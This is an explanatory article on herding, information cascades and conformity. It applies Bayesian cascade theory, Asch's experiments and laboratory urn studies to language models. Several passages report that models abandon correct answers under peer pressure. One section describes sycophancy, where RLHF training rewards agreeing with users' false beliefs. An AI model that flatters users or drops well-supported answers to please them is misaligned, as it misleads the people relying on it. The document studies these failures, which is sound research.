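# Herding and conformity in language models: when a model follows the crowd against its own better evidence

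## What herding, conformity and sycophancy mean

Herding happens when many decision-makers settle on the same choice after seeing one another's choices. Psychologists were running experiments on group pressure by the 1950s, and in the early 1990s economists began to model how choices spread along a line of people who watch each other. The same questions now arise for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model often receives other answers before it gives its own, such as a user's guess, a page of forum replies, or the output of other models working on the same task.

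Suppose a model working alone picks the right answer to a multiple-choice logic puzzle. An experimenter then gives it the same puzzle again, but first lists the answers of six other participants, who all chose the same wrong option. Should the model switch to their answer, and does it?

Language models sometimes give up a correct answer under group pressure. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested this with 3,299 questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o went wrong on 24.4% of those it had answered correctly alone. The rate depends heavily on the question. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 models against four unanimous peers. The models gave up 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for isolated facts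 without offering options. Every frontier model in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) moved towards the group's answer, though hardly at all when that answer was far from the model's own.

It is harder to say whether the model should switch, because it can't check the correct answer. Nothing in the prompt shows that the six are wrong, and on another question the same six might be correcting a mistake. The right response depends on how reliable they are, whether they answered independently, and how good the model's own evidence is.

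### Signals and odds

Economists divide a decision-maker's evidence into two parts. A private signal is evidence that only the decision-maker has, such as a ball drawn from an urn or a symptom that one doctor saw. For a language model, it is whatever information the model has about a question before it is given anyone else's answer. A public signal is the choices or answers of others that the decision-maker can see. The accuracy of a signal, q, is the probability that it points to the true answer.

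Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine the two. It is easiest to use with odds, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, here A and B:

odds of A after a signal = odds of A before it × (chance of that signal if A is true ÷ chance of that signal if B is true)

For a signal that favours A, the factor in brackets is q/(1 − q). If signals are right two times in three, the factor is 2/3 divided by 1/3, or 2, so each signal doubles the odds of the answer it favours. Someone who starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, moves to 2 to 1 in favour of A after one A signal. A second A signal would raise the odds to 4 to 1, while a B signal instead would return them to 1 to 1.

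Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. On this log-odds scale each signal adds or subtracts ln 2, about 0.69, provided the signals are independent: once the truth is fixed, one person's error tells nothing about another's. The scale also gives a compact way to describe mistakes. Suppose that someone with no initial leaning ends up with log-odds of

w₁ × (log-odds from the private signal) + w₂ × (log-odds from the public signal).

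The decision weights w₁ and w₂ both equal 1 under Bayes' rule. A person whose w₂ is 0.5 gives the crowd half the weight that Bayes' rule would, and a person whose w₂ is 2 gives it twice as much.

### A cascade worked by hand

In an information cascade, each person's best choice does not depend on their own private signal. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) illustrates this with a simple model. People choose in turn between A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Each person has one private signal, which is correct with probability q (here 2/3), and sees all earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Everyone reasons correctly and knows that the others do. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own signal.

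The first person has only their own signal and follows it, so their choice reveals that signal to everyone after them. Suppose they choose A. If the second person's signal is also A, the odds favor A by 4:1 and they choose A. If it is B, the odds are even and they choose B under the tie rule. The second choice therefore reveals a signal too. If the first two people both choose A, the third can infer two A signals. A B signal of their own only lowers the odds in favor of A from 4:1 to 2:1, so they still choose A.

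| Place in line | Own signal | Odds of A from earlier choices | Odds of A with own signal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | A |
| Second | A | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | A |
| Third | B | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | A |
| Fourth | B | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | A |

The third person would have chosen A whichever signal they received, so others learn nothing about that signal from the choice. The fourth person can work this out and has only the first two signals and their own to go on, and the same is true of the hundredth person.

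We can work out how often the group ends up wrong by taking the line two people at a time. The first two signals are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and split with probability 4/9. If they split, they cancel out, and the third person chooses as if first in line. This repeats until a pair agrees, and the chance that the agreeing pair is wrong is 1/9 divided by 5/9, or one in five. Ten people are enough to produce an agreeing pair 98% of the time. Once a pair has agreed, adding more people doesn't change the outcome, so one group in five stays on the wrong answer for good. A person choosing alone would be wrong one time in three, so watching others helps. But if people could see each other's signals instead of just their choices, a long enough line would almost certainly get it right.

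The one-in-five error rate depends on the tie rule. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), uses a model in which an indifferent chooser tosses a coin. Its formula gives an error rate of 2/7 at the same accuracy, because the coin toss sometimes makes the second person agree with the first.

A long cascade is much weaker evidence than it looks. Six independent A signals would give odds of 64 to 1, but the six identical choices in the line above give only 4 to 1. A model that is 95% sure of its own answer, odds of 19 to 1, should therefore defer to the six independent signals but not to the cascade. Cascades are also fragile. If someone publishes a single extra B signal, the public odds fall to 2 to 1, and the next person who holds a B signal has even odds and chooses B. The 2021 survey contrasts this with groups that punish deviants,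 where uniform behaviour is far more stable.

A herd can form without a cascade. People herd when they end up making the same choice, whereas in a cascade their private signals no longer affect which choice is best. For example, a whole line of people may choose A even though each of them would have switched to B on a strong enough signal. The choices alone look the same in both cases, which is why Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, also recorded their subjects' beliefs. People in a cascade are not being foolish. Everyone in the worked example made the best choice given what they knew, including those in the one group in five that got it wrong.

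### Conformity and Asch's lines

Conformity is a shift from the answer a person or model gives alone towards the answer a group gives. The term doesn't imply a mistake, since someone who drops a wrong answer because the group has the right one has also conformed. Qwen2-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, switched readily in both directions in a test by Weng and colleagues. When the six participants were right, it corrected 98.7% of its own mistakes, and when they were wrong, it went wrong on 95.3% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measure the two directions separately. Resistance is the share of correct answers a model keeps when a group gives a wrong one, and Receptivity is the share of wrong answers it corrects when the group gives the right one.

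Most tests of conformity in models descend from an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch reported in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956). Asch placed one male student in a group of seven to nine and coached all the others. The students took turns saying aloud which of three lines matched a standard line, and the uncoached student answered next to last. On 12 of the 18 trials, the others unanimously named a line that was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short. The task was easy, as 37 students who judged the lines alone made errors 0.7% of the time. The 123 students who faced a group made errors 36.8% of the time.

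Students varied widely around that average. About a quarter (24%) never gave a wrong answer, while 27% did so on eight or more of the twelve trials. Nearly two thirds of all answers were still correct, and Asch thought the lines influenced the students more than the group did. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes follow-up experiments in which students erred only 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. The rate then levelled off, and was 35.2% with six opponents. Having one partner who answered truthfully cut errors to a quarter of their usual level.

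When Asch afterwards interviewed the participants who had yielded, some had quickly decided "I am wrong, they are right." Others had gone along so as "not to spoil your results." Many suspected that the rest of the group were "sheep" following whoever spoke first, which is in effect a cascade, but they still went along with the group.

### Two reasons to follow a group

Those interviews mix two motives that Deutsch and Gerard (1955) set out to separate in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence is following others because one takes their answers as evidence about the truth. Normative influence is following others to fit in or win approval, regardless of the evidence. A person can be under both influences at once, or only one. For example, someone can repeat what the group says without believing it, or learn from an opponent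 they don't want to please.

Asch's experiment involved plenty of informational influence. If everyone in the room misjudges fewer than one line in a hundred, independently of the others, then one person's disagreement cancels the evidence of the subject's own eyes, and two people's disagreement outweighs it. A subject who did not know that the others were acting on instructions had some reason to doubt their own judgment.

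Deutsch and Gerard reran the experiment with 101 students, each facing three opponents. Subjects who answered face to face made an average of 7.08 errors in the group's direction, out of a possible 24. When subjects sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons, and saw lights showing what the others had supposedly chosen, the average fell to 5.92. It rose to 12.47 among subjects who sat behind the same partitions but were told that they were a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. A prize for accuracy gives people no reason to copy a mistake they can see, and seven of these fifteen subjects mentioned a sense of obligation to the others, so the increase looks normative.

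The errors that subjects still made behind the partitions are harder to interpret. Deutsch and Gerard attribute them to informational influence, since people judging alone make almost none. But they also acknowledge that many subjects did not realize their answers were anonymous, so some may still have feared disapproval.

### Sycophancy

Training can make a language model tend to agree with its users. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to score agreeing with users above correcting them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that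 optimising for such a reward makes agreement with false beliefs more common.

Sycophancy is a model agreeing with someone more than their evidence warrants, but not everyone measures it that way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia count how often a model endorses a user's false view. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, instead ask whether the support available at the time justified the change of answer, since the model cannot see the truth directly. The two approaches disagree about a user who quotes a misprint from a reputable textbook. Agreeing with that user counts as endorsing a false view, but it may be a sensible response to the evidence. They also disagree about a user who guesses right and offers no support, because agreeing does not endorse a false view but may still be unjustified.

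Judging by the evidence is more consistent with Bayes' rule, and *BASIL* (2025) also bases its measure of sycophancy on that rule. In the terms used above, a sycophantic model gives what someone tells it a decision weight greater than 1. A model that shows expertise-based deference uses a weight of 1, giving way to others only as far as their known reliability and independence justify. Both may lead a model to switch to the same answer on any single question, so we cannot distinguish them by counting switches.

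### How a crowd reaches a model

In most experiments, the experimenter invents the other participants' answers and writes them into the prompt. This scripted crowd is the counterpart of Asch's coached students. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), for instance, shows a model seven identical wrong answers and changes only their labels, attributing them to "human participants" in one run and "AI assistants" in another. Scripting puts every model under the same pressure and lets the experimenter decide when the group is wrong. The drawback is that the group's agreement is not evidence of the truth, although in ordinary life it usually is, and a model has no way to know that this case is different.

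Researchers also score the outcome differently. Weng and colleagues count any change from a correct answer to a wrong one after the model sees the group's answers, while Soffer and colleagues count only switches to the group's wrong answer. The difference is usually modest, since Hussain and Nielbo's models switched to their peers' answer in 84% to 89% of the cases where they abandoned their own. Still, conformity rates from different papers are not strictly comparable.

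A live crowd consists of other agents, usually language models, that work out their own answers and pass them on. Examples include teams of coding agents and systems in which several models debate a question before settling it. Their agreement can carry real information, though copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Each answer also becomes part of the public signal for the next agent, so an early mistake can spread to later agents, as it did in the worked cascade. A scripted crowd can measure a model's conformity, but it cannot reproduce this spread because only one participant is making decisions. To see whether models herd, an experimenter has to let them respond to one another's answers.

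## When a rational agent should ignore the crowd

A rational agent should keep its own answer when its private signal outweighs everything that the crowd's choices reveal. Both can be measured in log-odds, but the crowd's evidence is usually harder to estimate, because the number of members who agree is a poor guide to how much evidence they have. Ignoring the crowd here means only that the agent keeps its answer, since the crowd's choices should still affect its confidence in nearly every case.

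### How accurate the others are

Suppose an experienced doctor has to choose between two diagnoses, A and B, that seemed equally likely beforehand. Her examination points to B, and her examinations are right 90% of the time, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of B. Three junior colleagues, each right two times in three, then examine the patient separately, and all of them say A. Each vote doubles the odds of A, so the three together multiply them by 8. The odds still narrowly favour B, by 9 to 8, a probability of 53%, so the doctor should stay with B. If a fourth colleague also says A, the odds become 16 to 9 in favour of A, a probability of 64%, and she should switch.

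The number of votes it takes to change her mind depends heavily on how good the voters are.

| Accuracy of each colleague | Factor per vote | Unanimous votes needed to outweigh 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.22 | 11 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 6 |
| 67% | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 3 | 3 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 |

If the colleagues disagree, opposing votes of equal accuracy cancel and only the difference counts. A vote of 7 to 4 for A is as strong evidence as 3 to 0, so the doctor should keep her answer. Even a vote of 52 to 48 is as strong as 4 to 0, so in that case she should switch.

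These figures assume that the two mistakes are equally harmful. If wrongly choosing A would do five times as much harm as wrongly choosing B, she should choose A only when the odds of A pass 5 to 1, which takes six votes instead of four.

They also assume only two possible answers. When there are many, independent agreement is stronger evidence, because people who make unrelated mistakes rarely make the same one. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) models an extreme case in which people search for the one correct point on a line. False signals are spread evenly along the line, so two people who independently receive the same signal must both be right. In a less extreme case, the doctor faces 100 possible wrong diagnoses, all equally tempting. Her own signal favours B over A by 900 to 1, but each colleague's vote favours A over B by 200 to 1, so two votes are enough to outweigh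 her signal. Agreement loses this extra weight if one wrong answer is so tempting that most mistaken people choose it.

### Whether they answered independently

Now suppose that the junior colleagues see the patient one after another, and each hears the earlier diagnoses but not the findings behind them, as in the worked cascade. If six of them say A, only the first two answers reflect the colleagues' own findings, so the six answers together favor A by 4 to 1. The doctor should still choose B, which has odds of 9 to 4 in its favor, or a probability of about 69%, and the same is true if 600 colleagues say A. If undecided people toss a coin, as in the 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, the second person may have agreed by chance. The answers then favor A by only 5 to 2, and the doctor can be 78% sure of B.

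The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues generalises this into a "Two-Signal Principle". Under suitable conditions, when people choose in turn and see the earlier choices, those choices never reveal more evidence than two of the strongest signals any one of them could have. Once the public evidence exceeds one such signal, the next person follows it whatever their own signal, so the public evidence stops growing. For people who are right two times in three, the ceiling is 4 to 1. Anyone who is more than 80% sure of a different answer should ignore such a line of people, however long it is. The ceiling rises with their accuracy. If each person is right 75% of the time, it is 9 to 1, which would leave the doctor exactly undecided.

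Her dissent also changes what later people should do. If everyone knows how accurate she is, the next colleague sees odds of 9 to 4 in favour of B. A private signal for A only lowers the odds to 9 to 8, so the colleague still says B, and a new cascade starts, this time on the doctor's answer.

In practice the doctor may not know whether her six colleagues copied one another, but complete agreement is a reason to suspect it. Six independent people who are each right two times in three will all give the right answer only 9% of the time, whereas a line of such people who watch each other will do so 44% of the time. Suppose she begins 90% confident that her colleagues examined the patient separately, and thinks that otherwise they formed a line. Given both possibilities, their agreement favors their answer by exactly 10 to 1. If she begins by thinking the two equally likely, it favors their answer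 by only 4.7 to 1.

### Partly correlated opinions

Most crowds fall somewhere between full independence and copying. Their members may have read the same books or trained at the same school, and so they tend to make the same mistakes. A rough correction uses the correlation r between any two people's errors, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. The number of independent opinions that n correlated ones are worth is

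n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

Six opinions with a correlation of 0.6 count as 6/4, or 1.5, independent opinions. If each person is right two times in three, their unanimous vote is worth 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.8 to 1, and the doctor should keep her answer. Adding more people helps little because the effective number of opinions never rises above 1/r, where r is the correlation, so at 0.6 even a million opinions count as fewer than 1.7.

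The formula comes from averaging estimates of a quantity, such as a temperature. If n people's errors have the same variance and the same correlation between each pair, the average of their estimates is exactly as precise as the average of the number of independent estimates the formula gives. The formula is only approximate for votes between two options, because the correlation between pairs does not determine how often all six people agree. Suppose there is a 60% chance that all six repeat a single source, and otherwise they judge independently. A unanimous vote then favors its answer by 2.2 to 1. If instead each person separately has a 77% chance of repeating that source, the correlation between pairs is still 0.6, but a unanimous vote favors its answer by 3.3 to 1.

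The correlation that matters is between errors, and frequent agreement does not show that errors are correlated. Two doctors who are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, agree on 82% of patients, mostly because they are both right.

### Can a follower's opinion add evidence?

Philosophers have debated a version of this problem in which a novice must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, warns against simply counting how many other experts support each side. If a guru has a hundred disciples who accept whatever the guru says, their agreement gives the novice no more reason to believe a claim than the guru's word alone does.

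Bayes' rule shows why. Once we know that the leader has said A, a follower's agreement multiplies the odds of A by

chance that the follower agrees if the leader is right ÷ chance that the follower agrees if the leader is wrong.

A disciple who always agrees is as likely to agree when the leader is wrong as when the leader is right, so the disciple's factor is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of people in a cascade. But a follower can add evidence without solving the problem independently. Someone who checks the leader's reasoning, always accepts it when it is right and catches half of the mistakes has a factor of 1 divided by 0.5, or 2. An independent voter who is right two times in three has the same factor.

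*When experts disagree* (Coady, 2006) accepts that siding with the majority is often a bad idea, but rejects the principle that opinions add nothing unless they are independent. It argues that Goldman's formal argument for this principle relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the supporting examples are unconvincing. The principle is too strong when followers have chosen whom to follow. Suppose that six people each compare the records of two rival experts, and each has a 60% chance of picking the one who is right on the disputed question. If they judge independently and all pick the same expert, their agreement favours that expert's answer by 1.5 to the sixth power, or about 11 to 1, even though none of them has studied the question. Disciples born into a guru's sect made no such choice, so their agreement adds no evidence. An agent therefore needs to know how people came to follow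 a source.

Experts can also share evidence without copying each other. Suppose two radiologists each reach odds of 9 to 1 for A, partly from the same scan, which on its own supports A by 3 to 1. Multiplying their odds gives 81 to 1 but counts the scan twice. If the rest of their evidence is independent, the correct odds are 81 divided by 3, or 27 to 1. The same correction applies when an agent shares evidence with the crowd.

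### Strong signals and wrong herds

In the worked cascade, every signal has the same strength, so nobody ever has strong enough evidence to justify leaving the herd. Real evidence varies in strength. Most patients have ambiguous symptoms, for example, but occasionally a test is conclusive. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, show that what happens to a wrong herd depends on whether there is a limit to how strong a private signal can be.

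Suppose no signal can favour an answer by more than 3 to 1. Once the public odds of A reach 3 to 1, nobody's signal is strong enough to justify choosing B, and the herd can stay wrong forever. The herd can also settle on the wrong answer while the public odds approach 3 to 1 without reaching it, which economists call a limit cascade. But if arbitrarily strong signals sometimes occur, one can justify dissent however many people have already agreed. The line then eventually settles on the right answer, provided everyone has the same preferences and there are two possible truths.

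An example from the 2021 survey shows how a single dissenter can overturn a herd. Each person's signal is a number s between 0 and 1, and high numbers are more common when B is true. The signal multiplies the odds of B by s/(1 − s), which has no upper limit. Suppose the public odds favour A by 1,000 to 1. About one person in 500 will still have a signal strong enough to choose B if B is true, but only about one in a million will if A is true. Seeing someone choose B therefore multiplies the odds of B by about 2,000, which turns public odds of 1,000 to 1 for A into odds of about 2 to 1 for B.

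This depends on everyone trusting that a dissenter has reasoned correctly. It can also take a very long time. Under some distributions of signals, the average wait until the last wrong choice is infinite, and the survey notes that very slow learning may look just like learning that has stopped. Smith and Sørensen find that differences in taste can also block learning. When people want different things, their choices can stay split between two options forever without later people learning which is better, because they cannot tell whether a choice reflects evidence or preference.

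Whether a person should dissent depends on how strong their evidence is on the particular question. Someone who is right only 70% of the time overall may have conclusive evidence in one case, and should then ignore a crowd they would normally follow. When they are only guessing, they should defer even to people who are no more accurate than they are overall.

### When a price already reflects the crowd

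The price of a choice can also change as the crowd grows. Suppose a share will pay 1 if A is true and nothing if B is true, and dealers always set its price at the public probability of A. Two people have bought it, so the public odds of A are 4 to 1 and the price is 0.80. If the next trader has a B signal, the odds for that trader fall to 2 to 1 and the share is worth 0.67, so the trader should sell. A trader with an A signal would value it at 0.89 and should buy. If the price had stayed at 0.50, both would have bought.

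When the price adjusts after each trade, traders do best to follow their own signals. Each trade then reveals a signal, so the price keeps getting more accurate. Avery and Zemsky (1998) prove in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* that prices prevent herding when traders' private information concerns only how an event has affected the asset's value.

Herding becomes possible again when dealers are also unsure whether any event has occurred. They treat a run of purchases as mostly noise and raise the price slowly. Traders who know that something has happened take the same purchases as stronger evidence of good news, and may value the share above its price even when their own signal is bad. Avery and Zemsky find that this need not distort the price, since dealers discount trades made during herding. When the quality of traders' information is uncertain as well,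 herding can temporarily push the price far from the asset's value.

The trader who sells at 0.80 still thinks A is more likely than B. A price changes which action is most profitable, but it isn't a reason to believe a private signal over the crowd's evidence. Someone who has to say which answer is true has no price that makes disagreeing profitable, so the earlier conditions for ignoring the crowd apply.

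### What the others are trying to achieve

Everyone in the crowds discussed so far wanted to be right, but people also act alike for other reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) list several, such as punishment of those who deviate, a taste for conformity, and benefits from making the same choice as others. Where everyone drives on the left, a newcomer should too, whatever they think of the rule. There can be good reasons to go along with such choices, but they are poor evidence that an answer is true.

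People may also follow a crowd to protect their reputation. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, model managers who care how able the labour market thinks they are. "Smart" managers receive informative signals and "dumb" ones receive noise, but no manager knows which type they are. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and the market then judges them by their choices and the investment's outcome.

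Suppose half of all managers are smart, success and failure are equally likely, and all smart managers receive the same signal, which is right 75% of the time. The first manager invests, revealing a good signal, but the second has a bad signal and now thinks the investment is as likely to fail as to succeed. If the second manager refused to invest, the market would learn that the two signals differ and that at least one of the managers is dumb. Its estimate of the chance that the second manager is smart would fall from 50% to 33% on average. Copying the first manager avoids this. Once the market realises that second managers always copy, it learns nothing from their choice, so its estimate stays at 50%.

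Scharfstein and Stein thought that this result requires smart managers' errors to be correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that in this model the requirement holds only for one exact value of the initial odds. Suppose the numbers above stay the same, but the signals are independent and the initial chance of success is 60%. After the first manager has invested, a second manager with a bad signal still thinks that success is 60% likely. Claiming a good signal is then safer, because the claim will probably match the outcome. If the market assumes that the choice reveals the manager's signal, its expected estimate of this manager's ability is 49% after investing and 44% after refusing. The manager therefore invests even if success would earn the company 1 and failure would cost it 2, an average loss of 0.2.

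An outsider should give little weight to the second manager's agreement, because the manager would have agreed whatever their own signal was. Unlike people in an information cascade, these managers may make a choice they expect to lose money, because they care about their reputation and not the company's profit. Banerjee stresses that people in his model keep all the rewards of their decisions and still herd.

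### What following costs everyone else

Following a crowd can be the best choice for an individual and still leave the group worse off. Banerjee illustrates this with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, where A initially has a 51% chance of being better. A hundred people choose in turn, each with an equally reliable private signal, and 99 of the signals favour B. The one person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal favours B, which cancels the first signal and leaves the initial 51%, so they also go to A. The second person would have chosen A with either signal, so the third learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better.

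If the second person had gone to B, their chance of getting the better meal would have been 49% instead of 51%. But the third person would then have known that there was one signal for each restaurant, so they would have followed their own B signal and gone to B, as would everyone after them. The second person has no reason to consider this benefit to others. Banerjee calls the resulting loss a "herd externality".

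The group can therefore gain by preventing early choosers from seeing one another's choices. Suppose 100 people are choosing in the worked cascade, where each private signal is right two times in three. If everyone sees all the earlier choices, about 80 people choose correctly on average. If the first eleven choose without seeing anyone else's choice, only two thirds of them are right on average. But people later in the line can then see eleven choices that each reflect a private signal, and their accuracy settles at about 91%. The average number of correct choices rises to about 88. Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know their place in the line may all agree to such a rule in advance.

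The order in which people choose also affects how often they are right. If the first person in line is right 70% of the time and the rest are right two-thirds of the time, everyone else does best to copy the first, and the whole line is right 70% of the time. If the first person is right only 65% of the time, the second no longer defers, people's choices reveal more of their private signals, and a long line ends up right about 76% of the time. It can therefore help to have the best-informed people speak last. According to the 2021 survey, judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and some present-day courts, including those of the US Navy, use similar orders.

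New public evidence can also break a wrong cascade. The 1992 paper's calculation uses a line of 1,000 people whose private signals are right 75% of the time. Without new evidence, the line ends in the correct cascade 81% of the time. Publishing one extra signal on average along the way raises this to 86%, and publishing ten raises it to 98%.

People can avoid much of this loss and still benefit from following others if they can report more than their choice. In the worked cascade, the third person chooses A whichever signal they get. If asked for a probability instead, they would give A 67% after a B signal and 89% after an A signal, so everyone after them could tell which signal they had. The survey shows that this holds generally when people can match their actions to their beliefs so closely that even a small difference in evidence visibly changes what they do.

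### What an agent must know about a crowd

Before deciding whether to follow a crowd, an agent needs to know:

- how accurate its members are on this kind of question, and how strong the agent's own evidence is in this case;
- whether they answered before seeing one another's answers and, if not, who answered first;
- how much evidence they share with each other and with the agent;
- whether they were trying to be right, or had some other reason to agree;
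- whether others will learn from the agent's answer, in which case it should report its private signal separately from its final choice.

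## What people do in cascade experiments

In laboratory cascades, people usually follow others less often than would be profitable, because they give their own signal too much weight. They can also follow others too often, by treating copied choices as fresh evidence. Experimenters can identify these mistakes because they set the accuracy of every signal and can work out what each person should have chosen.

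### Two urns and six guesses

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the worked cascade into a game. One urn held two balls marked a and one marked b, and the other held one a and two b. The experimenters secretly picked one urn at random. Six people then took turns drawing a ball and guessing the urn. Everyone learned each guess but saw only their own ball. A right guess earned $2 and a wrong one nothing, whatever the others guessed, so the only reason to copy a guess was that it might be evidence about the urn.

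Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made a cascade rational. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, later compared 45 of these rounds with their own data, counting a cascade from the point where one urn led by two guesses. A cascade formed and lasted to the sixth guess in 64% of the 45 rounds, formed but was broken in 27%, and never formed in 9%. If everyone had followed Bayes' rule, and guessed according to their own ball when the odds were even, 73% of groups would have ended in a cascade on the right urn, 18% in one on the wrong urn, and 9% in none. Cascades therefore started about as often as Bayes' rule predicts, but they were less stable.

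People who broke a cascade had usually drawn a ball that contradicted it. Goeree and colleagues report that people guessed against the cascade more than 25% of the time when their ball contradicted it, and nearly 5% of the time when their ball agreed with it. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the game and added a version that rewarded conforming. Of their rounds with ten people, 62% ended in an unbroken cascade.

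### Longer lines

Six guesses are too few to show how long a cascade lasts, so Goeree and colleagues ran 13 sessions at Caltech and UCLA with 20 or 40 people guessing in turn. Each urn held nine balls, five or six of them in the urn's main colour. A right guess earned $1.00 and a wrong one $0.10, and people learned which urn was correct after each round.

| Signal accuracy | People in line | Rounds | Rounds with an unbroken cascade | Average cascades per round | Average length of a cascade |
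|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 5/9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 6/9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 6/9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

In the simple theory, each round has one cascade, which lasts to the end. All 322 experimental rounds had at least one cascade, but only 25 had one that nobody broke. More accurate signals made cascades last much longer, although the theory predicts almost no effect. In one extra session, where signals were right 75% of the time, the first cascade lasted to the end in 28 of 30 lines of twenty people.

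Breaking a cascade often helped the group. People who broke one had drawn a ball that contradicted it 84% of the time, so their guess gave everyone after them new evidence. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right more than 21% of the time, while less than 6% of right cascades that broke were followed by a wrong one. In the lines of 40 with the better signals, right cascades lasted 8.3 guesses on average, compared with 5.5 for wrong ones.

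Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people make a mistake less often the more they would lose by it, and everyone allows for the mistakes of others. A person who follows a cascade therefore always adds some information, because they might have broken it. Anderson and Holt's data give a rough idea of how much. If people break a cascade 25% of the time after a contrary ball and 5% of the time after a confirming one, and balls are right two times in three, each additional follower multiplies the odds that the cascade is right by about 1.08, while a break multiplies the odds that it is wrong by about 1.6. Ten more followers then add slightly more evidence than one ball does. They would add none if everyone were perfectly rational, whereas ten independent balls that all agreed would multiply the odds by 1,024.

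When Goeree and colleagues let their model include a bias towards one's own signal as well as random mistakes, they found strong evidence for the bias.

### Paying for a signal

People who undervalue other people's guesses should also be too willing to pay for evidence of their own. Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004) tested this in *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory* by having participants choose whether to buy a signal for a small fee.

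In theory, only the first person should buy a signal. Suppose signals are right two times in three and the first buyer guesses A, so the odds of A are 2 to 1. A second signal could raise those odds to 4 to 1 or lower them to even, but it could never make B the better guess. The second person should therefore copy the first rather than pay even a small price for a signal. The third person can work out that the second bought nothing, and is in the same position. Everyone then relies on the first person's signal and is right only two times in three.

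Participants bought far more signals than this. Each needless purchase cost the buyer money, though it could help the group if the buyer's guess then revealed something new. To find the cause, Kübler and Weizsäcker estimated how many steps ahead people reason. The first step is to see that a predecessor's guess probably reflects that person's signal. The next is to see that the predecessor was also interpreting other people's guesses, and to work out how. The estimates became much noisier with each step, and participants used only short chains of reasoning.

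### How much evidence it takes

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 cascade experiments, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 people, to measure how well people learned from others. His method doesn't depend on a theory of how people reason. Suppose 100 people in one experiment saw two guesses of A and then drew a b ball. If A was the right urn for 65 of them, guessing A despite their own ball would have been right 65% of the time. Weizsäcker calculated this rate for each combination of signal and earlier guesses, then compared it with what people chose. The rate already reflects earlier players' mistakes, so those mistakes are not a reason to ignore earlier guesses when the rate favours following them.

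Someone who judges the evidence correctly should drop their own signal once it is more likely to be wrong than right. The average player did so only when the odds against the signal passed 2 to 1. When following others would have earned them more, players did so only 44% of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, their earnings in these cases were 53% of the possible payoff, hardly more than they would have earned by tossing a coin. The third person in the worked cascade, who has seen two guesses of A and holds a B signal, faces odds of exactly 2 to 1, so the standard experiment puts many people close to the point where the average player is undecided.

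People did worst when the earlier guesses contradicted their own signal. Those third in line or later were then 14 to 20 percentage points less likely to choose the better option, even after Weizsäcker controlled for how much they stood to gain. When the earlier guesses were unanimous, people near the front of the line still mostly followed their own signals, while those further back learned from the others fairly quickly.

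Part of the measured bias comes from the method. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on the paper, point out that the balls drawn in a small experiment can by luck be more or less accurate than the urns imply. Participants knew what the urns contained but not how accurate the draws had turned out to be, so it is unfair to judge their choices by that accuracy. In four of the treatments, the estimates implied that the first person in line should bet against their own ball.

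Ziegelmeyer and colleagues checked how much this matters by simulating players who weigh all the evidence correctly but choose with some random error. Weizsäcker's method wrongly found a bias in these players. Half of the noisier players appeared to give up their own signal only once the chance that it was wrong reached 66%, and half of the less noisy ones at 56%, when the correct figure was 50% for both. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the true contents of the urns, on a dataset that overlaps about 95% with the original. Their dataset omits, among other things, Cipriani and Guarino's trading experiment, which gave people three possible actions instead of two.

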